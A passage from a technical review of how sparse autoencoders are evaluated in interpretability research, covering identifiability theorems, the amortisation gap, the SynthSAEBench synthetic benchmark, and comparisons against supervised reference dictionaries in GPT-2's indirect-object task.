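for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below 1. In other words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length. If this holds for codes with 2k active features, two different k-sparse codes can't give the same activation, because the difference between them would then decode to zero despite having a positive length. When δ is small, clearly different codes also give clearly different activations, so a little noise does little harm. But verifying the property directly is hopeless. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 10⁹⁶ different sets of 40, and each would need a check.

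Random directions avoid the need to check, because they satisfy the RIP with high probability if the number of dimensions d is large enough:

d ≥ C k ln(N/k)

Here N is the number of features and C is a constant that does not depend on d, k or N. The requirement grows slowly with N. For a million features with 100 active at a time, k ln(N/k) is about 921, so a layer with a few thousand dimensions is large enough unless C is large. Having far more features than dimensions is therefore not an obstacle in itself.

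### Twenty active features in 100 dimensions

The synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, on which several SAE designs recovered almost none of the features, had 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active features per input. The bound gives

20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 20 × 5.08 ≈ 102

Whether the experiment's 100 dimensions are enough depends on C. If C is 1, they are almost exactly at the limit, but nothing in the theory justifies that value. If C is 2, the data would need 203 dimensions, and the experiment is well outside the guarantee. If C is 0.5, 51 would be enough. The constant depends on how much noise the method has to tolerate, which algorithm it uses, and whether it must succeed on every sparse code or only on most. Klindt and colleagues leave the constant out when they plot the bound for real models, so their plots show how the requirement scales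 but not where the boundary lies. The experiment's inputs also have 20 active features only on average, and an input with 25 would need 121 dimensions even if C is 1.

The other two conditions give very different limits for the same data. In 100 dimensions, any 100 random directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so without noise, codes with up to 50 active features are unique. The coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for a single active feature, because by a rough calculation the closest two of the 3,200 directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Both results can hold because low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Linear independence guarantees that the code is unique, but it doesn't provide a way to find that code among the roughly 5 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of 20 features.

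The experiment is more informative than the bound because TopK succeeded when firing rates were equal, which showed that the directions could be found. It is harder to tell whether an SAE could also have found the right codes, because each code must be inferred from a single activation, which contains much less information than the millions used to learn the directions.

### When the dictionary is unknown

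SAEs have to learn the directions as well as the codes. The same spark condition is still enough for uniqueness if the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of features.

The reason is geometric. Suppose exactly two features fire at a time. When features 1 and 2 fire, the activation lies in the plane that contains f₁ and f₂. When features 1 and 3 fire, it lies in another plane, which meets the first in a line along f₁. Any other dictionary that fits the data with two active latents must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines where they meet. With five features in four dimensions there are ten planes, and three random activations from each, 30 in all, are enough to determine the dictionary.

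Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early theorem of this kind in 2006. Their proof assumed that any rival dictionary also satisfies the spark condition and that its codes are as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer removed those assumptions, so their theorem rules out every rival of the same size whose codes are sparse enough. They conclude that any algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly within the sparsity limit must have found the true dictionary.

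The theorem appears to restore reconstruction as a test of SAEs only under demanding conditions. It allows no noise or reconstruction error, whereas the SAEs that missed nearly all the features in the 100-dimensional experiment had an explained variance of only about 0.7. The rival dictionary must also have exactly as many directions as there are true features, which nobody knows for a real network.

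The required number of samples is an even bigger problem. Hillar and Sommer's random construction takes k + 1 activations from every possible set of k active features. For 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 10⁵³ activations. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. The theorem shows only that its number is sufficient, and the TopK result suggests that far fewer can be enough in practice, but no real training set comes close to meeting the theorem's condition.

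Real features also don't occur in every combination. In the animal and elephant example, every input that activates "elephant" also activates "animal". We can find the direction of "animal" from animals that are not elephants, but no intersection isolates the direction of "elephant", so the data determine only the plane that contains both. For any δ between 0 and 1, the direction f₂ + δf₁ fits as well as f₂, and training moves through the resulting dictionaries towards absorption.

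In that example, a stricter sparsity limit makes the solution unique but wrong. Every activation is zero, f₁ or f₁ + f₂, so if we allow at most one active latent per input, the only two-direction dictionary that fits is the absorbed one, f₁ and f₁ + f₂. A proof that a dictionary is unique therefore shows that it contains the true features only if the assumption about how many features are active is correct.

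### The limits of a one-step encoder

Even if the data determine a dictionary and its codes, an SAE may be unable to compute them. Traditional sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every activation in a single step, an approach called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best possible ones. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

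The three spokes show how the gap arises. Suppose the first feature fires with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.4. The activation is f₁ + 0.4f₂, and its dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. A ReLU turns these into the code (0.8, 0, 0), so the weaker feature disappears. The correct code is (1, 0.4, 0), and a per-input solver could find it because it is the only non-negative code with at most two active features that reproduces this activation.

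Changing the encoder weights can't fix this. To read the first feature correctly, the encoder needs a vector e with e·f₁ = 1. The reading must stay the same when the second or third feature also fires, so e·f₂ and e·f₃ must both be 0. But f₂ and f₃ point in different directions in a plane, and the only vector in the plane at right angles to both is zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that if at least two features can fire together and there are more features than dimensions, no encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can recover every sparse code exactly.

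This is a worst-case result. An encoder could still do well on most inputs, or get nearly the right strengths. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier theorems in which simple encoders succeed with high probability on random codes if they start near the right dictionary. The worst-case result also doesn't apply to encoders with several steps.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic activations, generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and inferred codes after one-to-one pairing. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, per-input sparse coding beat the SAE by more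 than 10% on codes and about 10% on directions. A poor encoder can therefore also make the dictionary less accurate, because training adjusts the directions to fit the codes the encoder produces.

Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a more powerful one might find features that the network can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since many layers of computation produce the activations. On activations from GPT-2, they compared a standard SAE with one whose encoder had a hidden layer. In an automated interpretability test, the latents from the more powerful encoder had a median F1 of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the standard SAE. This shows that a complex encoder needn't make latents harder to describe, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. Per-input sparse coding did no better than the standard SAE on this test, although O'Neill and colleagues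 think they didn't train it well.

Nelson and colleagues separated the encoder from the dictionary more cleanly. They generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active. Here k ln(N/k) is 185, well below the 768 dimensions, so this case is much easier than the one with 100 dimensions. They trained SAEs that allow negative strengths and compared pairs of training runs. The matched directions had an average similarity of 0.94, but on a typical input the two SAEs agreed on only about 26 of the 40 active latents. Nelson and colleagues then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a solver that picks latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths. Agreement rose to about 38 of 40. An encoder with five steps did better still, reaching nearly perfect agreement on both directions and codes.

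On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the runs agreed less on which latents were active. Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is now the main obstacle. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not exact sums of 40 features out of 4,096, so a better encoder has no single correct code to find. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

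Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, group related latents to balance the computation needed to optimise codes for each input against the limits of one shared encoder. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that codes closer to the optimum don't necessarily represent the intended features. If the dictionary has absorbed "animal" into "elephant", a perfect solver will only compute the absorbed codes more accurately.

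### Recovery theorems for SAEs

The results on dictionaries apply to any method that meets their conditions. Some researchers have also tried to prove when an SAE itself finds the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, studied a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They claimed that three conditions are necessary and sufficient for unique recovery: the true features are extremely sparse, the SAE has a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK, and it has at least as many latents as there are true features.

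The proof of sufficiency takes the limit where each feature's probability of firing approaches zero, so almost every nonzero activation has exactly one active feature. An SAE with the true directions reads that feature correctly, and the ReLU sets the other readings to zero, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. When the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this is the only solution that minimizes the error.

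These assumptions are much stronger than ordinary sparsity. In the data with 3,200 features, each feature was inactive on 99.4% of inputs, but only about 4 inputs in 100 million would have exactly one active feature. The ban on positive dot products also limits the number of features to 2d in d dimensions, or 200 in 100 dimensions. TopK doesn't need this ban if it keeps only the largest reading, but it still needs activations with a single active feature.

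Cui and colleagues' argument that extreme sparsity is necessary has an error in its counterexample. The counterexample has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths (1, 1, 0). They state that the SAE returns (1, 0, 0), but the multiplication gives (1, 1, 0), which is the correct code. The example would work with strengths (1, 1, 1), because the second and third features would cancel.

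A revised version, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), drops the claim of necessity and argues instead that SAEs generally fail unless the features are extremely sparse. It uses two new examples:

| Directions | True strengths | SAE's code | Sparser code with the same activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
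| Three spokes at 120° | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |

Cui and colleagues attribute both failures to the SAE, but the last column, which follows from their numbers, suggests that superposition causes the first and that superposition and the amortisation gap both contribute to the second. In the first example, the second and third features point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The activation is identical to one with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so no decoder could recover the original values, and the SAE returns the sparsest code that fits. In the second example, the original strengths are again unrecoverable, but the SAE also misses the sparser code, which a better encoder could find.

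To remedy this, they propose weighting the reconstruction error. The ordinary loss weights every coordinate of the activation equally, but their weighted SAE gives more weight to coordinates that seem to represent few features and less to those where many features interfere. They estimate the degree of mixing from each coordinate's variance, because the true degree is unknown. On synthetic data whose features were not very sparse, the weighting brought the codes closer to the true feature strengths. On Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The synthetic result is better evidence of recovery, because interpretability scores can be high even for SAEs trained on random networks. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the shared-weight model also limits how far the theory applies to language models.

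### A correct dictionary with incorrect codes

An overcomplete dictionary can have the correct directions and reconstruct an activation exactly, yet still give the wrong codes. The three spokes add up to zero, so increasing all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. With the true dictionary, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.3, 0.3, 0.3) both reconstruct f₁ exactly, but the second gives nonzero strengths to two features that are absent.

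*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026, derives upper and lower bounds on this kind of error. The upper bound depends on the sparsity of the codes and on the dictionary's coherence, so it allows larger errors when directions overlap more. The lower bound comes from instability in how the encoder and decoder interact. The proposed fix adds a training penalty that encourages self-consistent codes. It improved recovery in synthetic experiments and doesn't change the SAE's architecture.

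Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. To exclude such dictionaries, they used a weaker, measurable version of the RIP that applies only to combinations of latents that fire on pairs of real inputs. They then estimated how far the active directions are from perpendicular. The measure is 0 for exactly perpendicular directions and about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so its active directions overlap considerably more than random ones would. Penalising this overlap during training reduced the score of a similar SAE that allows negative strengths from 0.18 to 0.11.

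With this weaker property, Nelson and colleagues proved that any two SAEs with low enough reconstruction error must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. If the true features and their codes also meet the theorem's conditions, any trained SAE that meets them must be close to the truth. But the theorem also requires that, for each feature, there are two inputs that share that feature and no others. "Elephant" fails this requirement because any two elephant inputs also share "animal".

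### Which assumptions can be checked

Researchers can test some of these assumptions on a real network, but often only for the features an SAE has learned.

| Assumption | Can we check it on a real network? |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction is exact or nearly so | Yes |
| Directions that fire together overlap little | For learned directions only |
| Features occur in enough different combinations | For learned latents only |
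| The dictionary has the right size | No |
| The sparsity limit matches the true number of active features | Only indirectly, for example from the overlap between latents |
| Features add up linearly | In part, by combining inputs such as the elephant and the ball |

The first assumption is the easiest to check, and current SAEs don't meet it. On Pythia activations scaled to length 1, Nelson and colleagues' SAEs had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18. Their guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, and it's unclear how much of it holds at these levels.

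Checks on learned latents can also be misleading. The true dictionary for animals and elephants fails the requirement for varied combinations, because "elephant" never fires without "animal". In the absorbed dictionary, the two latents never fire together, so a researcher who tested that SAE would find that each latent often fires alone, as the theorem requires. The researcher would have no sign that the true "elephant" feature never fires alone.

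Each SAE design adds its own assumptions about how concepts are structured. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with specific structures and found that each design failed to recover concepts that didn't match its assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, found some of the concepts the others had missed, including ones that occupy different numbers of dimensions and ones that no flat boundary can separate. They could tell what each SAE had missed because they had put the concepts into the data themselves.

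## Recovery of known features in synthetic data

Researchers who build synthetic activations from chosen features can check an SAE's latents directly against those features. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. If an SAE misses the features when this is true by construction, it will probably also miss them in a language model, where it may be only roughly true. Success is weaker evidence, because synthetic data can be much easier than real activations. For example, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active at a time. By default, it gives its SAEs 100 latents and lets five fire, matching the data in two numbers that nobody knows for a real network. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes its features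 fire independently so that the data meet the theory's assumptions exactly. Such experiments are good checks on the mathematics, but they don't test whether a network's activations meet the same assumptions.

### From the nearest latent to one-to-one matching

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made synthetic data from twice as many random feature directions as dimensions. Some features fired more often than others, and some tended to fire together. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and scored them by the nearest-latent average. The SAEs recovered nearly all the features across an almost tenfold range of penalties. When the penalty was too low, they reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the synthetic result, but noted that the original method had struggled on real models.

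Recovery also stayed high when the dictionary had up to eight times as many latents as features. Sharkey and colleagues took this to suggest that researchers who don't know the number of features could simply make the dictionary large. But the nearest-latent average leaves out every latent that isn't the closest to some feature. With 100 features and 800 latents, an SAE could score a perfect 1 even if 700 of its latents matched nothing, and on a real network nobody would know which 100 to trust.

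The score is also too high for blended latents, such as one halfway between two features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* treats such blends as a failure of SAE training and offers its models for testing remedies. One-to-one matching penalises blends but not surplus latents. Its score averages only over the matched pairs, so the SAE with 700 useless latents would still score 1.

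Both scores are averages, so they don't show how recovery varies across features. Suppose an SAE in a 768-dimensional space has a matching score of 0.79. Every feature could have a match of 0.79, or three-quarters could have perfect matches and the rest only chance matches of about 0.15. Counting the features above a threshold distinguishes the two cases, but which one looks better depends on the threshold. At 0.8, the SAE has recovered no features in the first case and 75% in the second. At 0.75, it has recovered all of them in the first case and still 75% in the second. Reporting the whole distribution of similarities is therefore safer.

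### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

Most early synthetic tests were small, and each paper built its own, so their results were hard to compare. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench as a larger, standard test. It generates activations as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and push them slightly apart.
2. Give each feature a firing rate, from 40% of inputs for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The rates follow a power law, as word frequencies do.
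3. For each input, draw one number per feature from a bell curve, with slight correlations between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. For a firing rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Features with correlated numbers fire together more often than chance.
4. Give each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
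5. Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Switch off any child whose parent is inactive, and let at most one child of each parent fire. Make a child's strength rise and fall with its parent's.
6. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, add the results, and add a constant vector.

Step 5 would make child features fire too rarely, so the benchmark first raises their firing rates. For example, if a parent fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 2%, dividing 2% by the parent's 10% gives each child a starting rate of 20%. A correction for competition between siblings then raises it to 32%.

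Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions of the 16,384 synthetic features overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. This is possible with so few features because overlap depends heavily on the number of dimensions but only weakly on the number of features.

An average input has about 34 active features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also always have fewer latents than there are features. They trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting.

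### Results on the benchmark

The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 active ones, so an L0 of 25 is a natural setting for comparing the designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages:

| Design | F1 | Matching score | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
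| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Matching Pursuit ranks first on explained variance and Matryoshka fourth, yet Matryoshka has the highest F1 and matching scores. Results on language models are similar. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on most tasks despite weaker reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs have reconstructed well but done poorly on tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this agreement between synthetic and language-model results as a sign that the synthetic data are realistic enough to be useful.

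The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka reaches an F1 of 0.86 and BatchTopK and JumpReLU reach 0.82, but BatchTopK has a slightly higher matching score than Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the other designs' improvement at this setting to absorption, and Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to latents that stop firing. When each design uses its better setting, Matryoshka leads by 0.88 to 0.82 on F1 and by 0.79 to 0.76 on the matching score.

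The F1 column is an average over latents, each paired with the feature closest to it in direction, so it doesn't penalise duplicates. If all ten latents of an SAE were perfect copies of one feature out of ten, its F1 would be 1. Uniqueness is meant to catch this. It is the number of different features that the latents pair with, divided by the number of latents, so the ten copies would score 0.1. But uniqueness doesn't measure how good the matches are. By a rough calculation, 4,096 random directions would score about 0.88, because few of them would share a closest feature. The ReLU SAEs score barely above that. The Matching Pursuit SAEs score below it, which means that their latents cluster around some features and leave others without a match.

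Recovery of directions and detection of firing can also improve or worsen separately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths vary more, the matching score rose for every design while F1 fell. Occasional very strong firings make a direction easier to find, but weak firings become hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. At high variability, the plain ReLU SAE had the best matching score.

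To find out how well a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on the activations, using the true firings as labels. For the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. The SAEs therefore miss information that is present in the activations and easy to read. Like a JumpReLU latent, each probe thresholds a single dot product, so the ordinary encoder could in principle detect these features much better than it does, even though the amortisation gap prevents it from computing perfect codes. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because SAEs have no labels and must also reconstruct the activation.

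### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, each to fit the remainder left by the earlier ones. When many latents share a space with few dimensions, some latent will overlap with almost any remainder by chance. If that latent's direction has a cosine similarity of c with the remainder, subtracting its contribution removes a share c² of the remainder's squared length, so the reconstruction improves even if the corresponding feature is inactive.

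This gain is larger in fewer dimensions. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remainder in 256 dimensions but less than 1% in 1,536. An ordinary encoder benefits less because it computes all its latents at once from the original activation, so it can't match them to the remainder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested crowding by keeping the number of features fixed and varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. More crowding lowered explained variance for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it raised explained variance but lowered the matching score and F1. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs fit the accidental overlap between directions, and suggest that this could be why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice.

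### SAEs or the linear hypothesis

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that no SAE design perfectly recovers their synthetic features, even though those features are linear directions. They conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the hypothesis that concepts are linear. This challenges a common explanation for why SAEs do badly on language models when they do, which is that the models' concepts aren't linear directions.

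The probes support the first half of this conclusion, at least for the synthetic data. The second half doesn't follow, because the benchmark assumes linear features and so can't test whether a language model has them. It shows that SAEs can fail even when the features are linear, so their failure on a real network is poor evidence against the linear hypothesis. But a real network could still have nonlinear concepts, even if SAEs are also bad at finding linear ones.

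Real activations may also be easier for SAEs than these synthetic ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their correlations, the depth of the trees or the degree of overlap. The standard settings make most correlations outside the trees very weak. The published recipe implies a typical correlation of only about 0.05 between the numbers that determine whether two features fire. The trees are much stricter, since a child never fires without its parent or alongside a sibling. Real concepts might have looser hierarchies and stronger correlations.

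When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates and depth of the trees, Matryoshka still had the best recovery and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction. The ranking of the designs therefore doesn't depend much on those choices, although how far SAEs fall short could.

### The effect of a narrow dictionary

The matching score leaves out the 12,288 features that a 4,096-latent SAE has no room for, but they can still distort the latents the SAE learns. Suppose a parent feature has a latent and its four children don't, and each child fires on a fifth of the parent's inputs with the same strength as the parent. Reconstruction error is lowest when the latent's direction is the parent's direction plus 0.2 times each child's. If all five feature directions are perpendicular, the latent's cosine similarity with the parent is 1/√1.16, or 0.93, even though it fires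 on exactly the same inputs as the parent.

This situation is common in SynthSAEBench. The 4,096 most frequent features include every root, every feature on the first two levels below the roots, and 1,408 of the 8,192 features on the lowest level. An SAE that learned exactly these features would miss all four children of 1,696 parents.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a March 2026 account of work on the benchmark, estimates the total effect. It describes a 4,096-latent decoder trained on the true feature strengths, so that every latent fired perfectly, but the matching score was still only about 0.87. Matryoshka's 0.79 is much closer to this figure than to 1. In the benchmark audit, Chanin built a dictionary of the same width from the true directions and it scored 1, but training it for reconstruction would move it away from those directions.

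Chanin and Garriga-Alonso anticipate this objection. They treat the narrow dictionary as part of the problem SAEs must solve, because researchers need SAEs that find clean features even when there are too few latents for all of them. That is a reasonable goal for designers, but it means that a score below 1 on the standard test combines the effects of too few latents and poor training.

### Enough latents for every feature

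Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, separated the two by training dictionaries with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They also introduced BeFOND, a method with no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly revises its estimate of which latents are on, lowering a latent's estimate when other latents already account for the same part of the activation. It also corrects for rarity when it updates the dictionary. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature that fires on one input in 2,000 has only 1/200 as much influence on its latent's direction as one that fires on one in ten, so rare features take much longer to learn.

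| Method | Matching score | F1 | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 5,159 |
| ReLU | 0.65 | 0.64 | 149 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 or 1 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those for narrow SAEs, because Vafaii and colleagues made the strength of a child independent of its parent's, calculated F1 from one-to-one pairs, and averaged over all features, including the rarest. The differences within the table are still large. Extra latents alone didn't solve the problem, since about half of JumpReLU's never fired. Its score of 0.48 is roughly what we would expect if the working latents had matches of 0.8 and the dead ones matched only by chance.

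Better training removed much of the deficit. When Vafaii and colleagues added methods for keeping latents alive and adjusted L0 and the learning rate, the matching score rose to 0.81 for BatchTopK, 0.84 for Matryoshka and 0.86 for JumpReLU, in one run each. The data therefore contained enough information to find most of the features, but the original SAEs did not use it. This is stronger evidence than the narrow test that the SAEs caused the deficit, because it rules out a shortage of latents.

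The results also weaken the case against more powerful encoders. Matching Pursuit did better here than any of the other standard designs in their original form. On the narrow test, about nine of the 34 active features have no latent, and Matching Pursuit may do worse there because it uses the wrong latents to approximate the missing features. This should happen less when every feature has a latent. Even with 4,096 latents, Vafaii and colleagues found a matching score of 0.68 for Matching Pursuit in 256 dimensions, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU. Its weakness on the standard benchmark seems to come from combining its encoder with a narrow dictionary, not from the encoder alone.

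The synthetic data probably explains part of BeFOND's near-perfect F1. BeFOND's latents are either on or off, which suits data where most features fire at nearly the same strength each time, especially once a child feature's strength no longer depends on its parent's. A network whose features vary widely in strength would be a harder test.

### From synthetic scores to language models

The best evidence that the synthetic data resemble a real network would be that autoencoder designs that do better on the synthetic data also do better on the network. So far, the evidence is mixed.

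In the March 2026 experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked largely on its own to improve an SAE for SynthSAEBench. It proposed changes, trained SAEs and built on the ones that scored best. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and the matching score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change added a correction step to the encoder. After the first pass, the SAE calculates what its reconstruction missed and uses 30% of the resulting adjustment to revise the latent activations. One correction worked best, and more than three tended to raise explained variance while the latents matched the true features less well, much as in Matching Pursuit.

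These SAEs were trained without access to the true features, but Claude used those features to decide which designs to keep. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* suggests that some of the gain is specific to this one synthetic model. On language models, the 30% correction seemed to break the SAE, and with smaller corrections the benchmark scores were too noisy to show a clear benefit. A proper test of one change could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. In the discussion below the write-up, another researcher reported that Claude agents had found a different method, which removes latents that contribute little to the reconstruction and reached an F1 of 0.989. That method had not yet been tested on a real network.

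BeFOND has done better outside synthetic data. Vafaii and colleagues trained it and several SAE designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using the same 50 million tokens. With about 524,000 latents, BeFOND scored 0.83 on RAVEL, compared with 0.75 for BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs. In Chanin's audit, RAVEL was the task score that proved both repeatable and sensitive to directions, so this gain is meaningful. On one-latent probing, BeFOND scored 0.789, only slightly ahead of Matryoshka at 0.774.

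The Claude experiment describes a plan to test SAE designs on a set of synthetic models with different correlations, frequencies and hierarchies. An improvement that held across all of them would be less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice of settings. But if all the models still built activations by adding up fixed directions, the tests would not show how an SAE behaves when a network represents concepts in another way.

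## Comparison with labelled concepts in real networks

Testing SAEs on a real network requires no assumptions about how activations are built, but nobody knows the network's true features. As a compromise, researchers choose a narrow setting where people can name some concepts that the network very probably represents, such as the pieces on a chessboard. They label each input with these concepts and check whether an SAE's latents match the labels. The labels are only a guess at the network's own features, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE has failed.

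### A reference dictionary for one kind of sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Earlier research had roughly worked out how the network does it. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore labelled each sentence with three attributes: the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

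From these labels they computed a reference, which they call a supervised feature dictionary. It has one direction for each value of each attribute. For example, the direction for "the name to predict is Mary" is

u(Mary) = (average activation when the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

If these averages were (1.5, 1.8) and (1, 2), the direction would be their difference, (0.5, −0.2). The other two attributes vary independently of the answer, so their effects average out. Adding three directions, one per attribute, to the overall average gives a reconstruction of the activation. If the activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, its directions shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, so a badly chosen label should not produce a convincing direction.

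Makelov and colleagues then compared SAEs with this reference in three ways:

- Approximation: they replaced the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions, and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct name survived. They also did the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping only the error, which should destroy the preference.
- Control: they edited one attribute, for example by subtracting u(Mary) and adding u(Anna). The edit succeeds if the network predicts the same name as it does when it receives the activation from a sentence that really contains the new name.
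- Interpretability: they used F1 to compare when each latent fires with the values of the attributes.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that edits made with the reference gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time.

An SAE might spread "Mary" over several latents, so the control test doesn't require one particular latent. For each edit, a search chooses up to k latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. With k = 2, the search can swap one latent for another, as the reference does. But an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 latents, would allow any edit with one swap, even though it doesn't separate the attributes. To catch this, the test also measures how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes.

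Plain ReLU SAEs were much worse at control than the reference, but Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with it. These SAEs had two advantages they wouldn't have on ordinary text. They trained only on sentences of this kind, and the TopK SAEs used three latents per activation, as many as the reference. In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs whose directions stayed random, although the random ones had the advantage of training on the task's own sentences.

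The web-text SAEs were plain ReLU designs with little tuning. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* attributes the better results to a more exhaustive search for SAEs that do well on the control test. The early low scores were therefore partly due to poor training, though this kind of search needs labels.

### A missed concept and a divided one

The activations of one attention head contain both the name to predict and the repeated name. Deleting either changes the network's preference for the correct answer by a similar amount, so the network uses both. Yet across a wide range of settings, SAEs found latents for many of the names to predict but missed most of the repeated names. The reference directions for the names to predict were slightly longer, which suggested that the stronger signal was hiding the weaker one. Makelov and colleagues tested this by subtracting part of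 the stronger signal from the activations and training new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names the SAEs found.

SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. It has only two values, but they split it among ten or more latents, each firing on a small group of sentences with no clear theme. Makelov and colleagues found something similar in a toy model whose activations form two round clouds. With enough latents, a suitable randomly initialised SAE reaches a lower loss than an ideal one with a single latent per cloud. They don't necessarily count this as a failure, because a two-valued attribute might not be part of the sparsest description of the activations.

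### Chess and Othello boards

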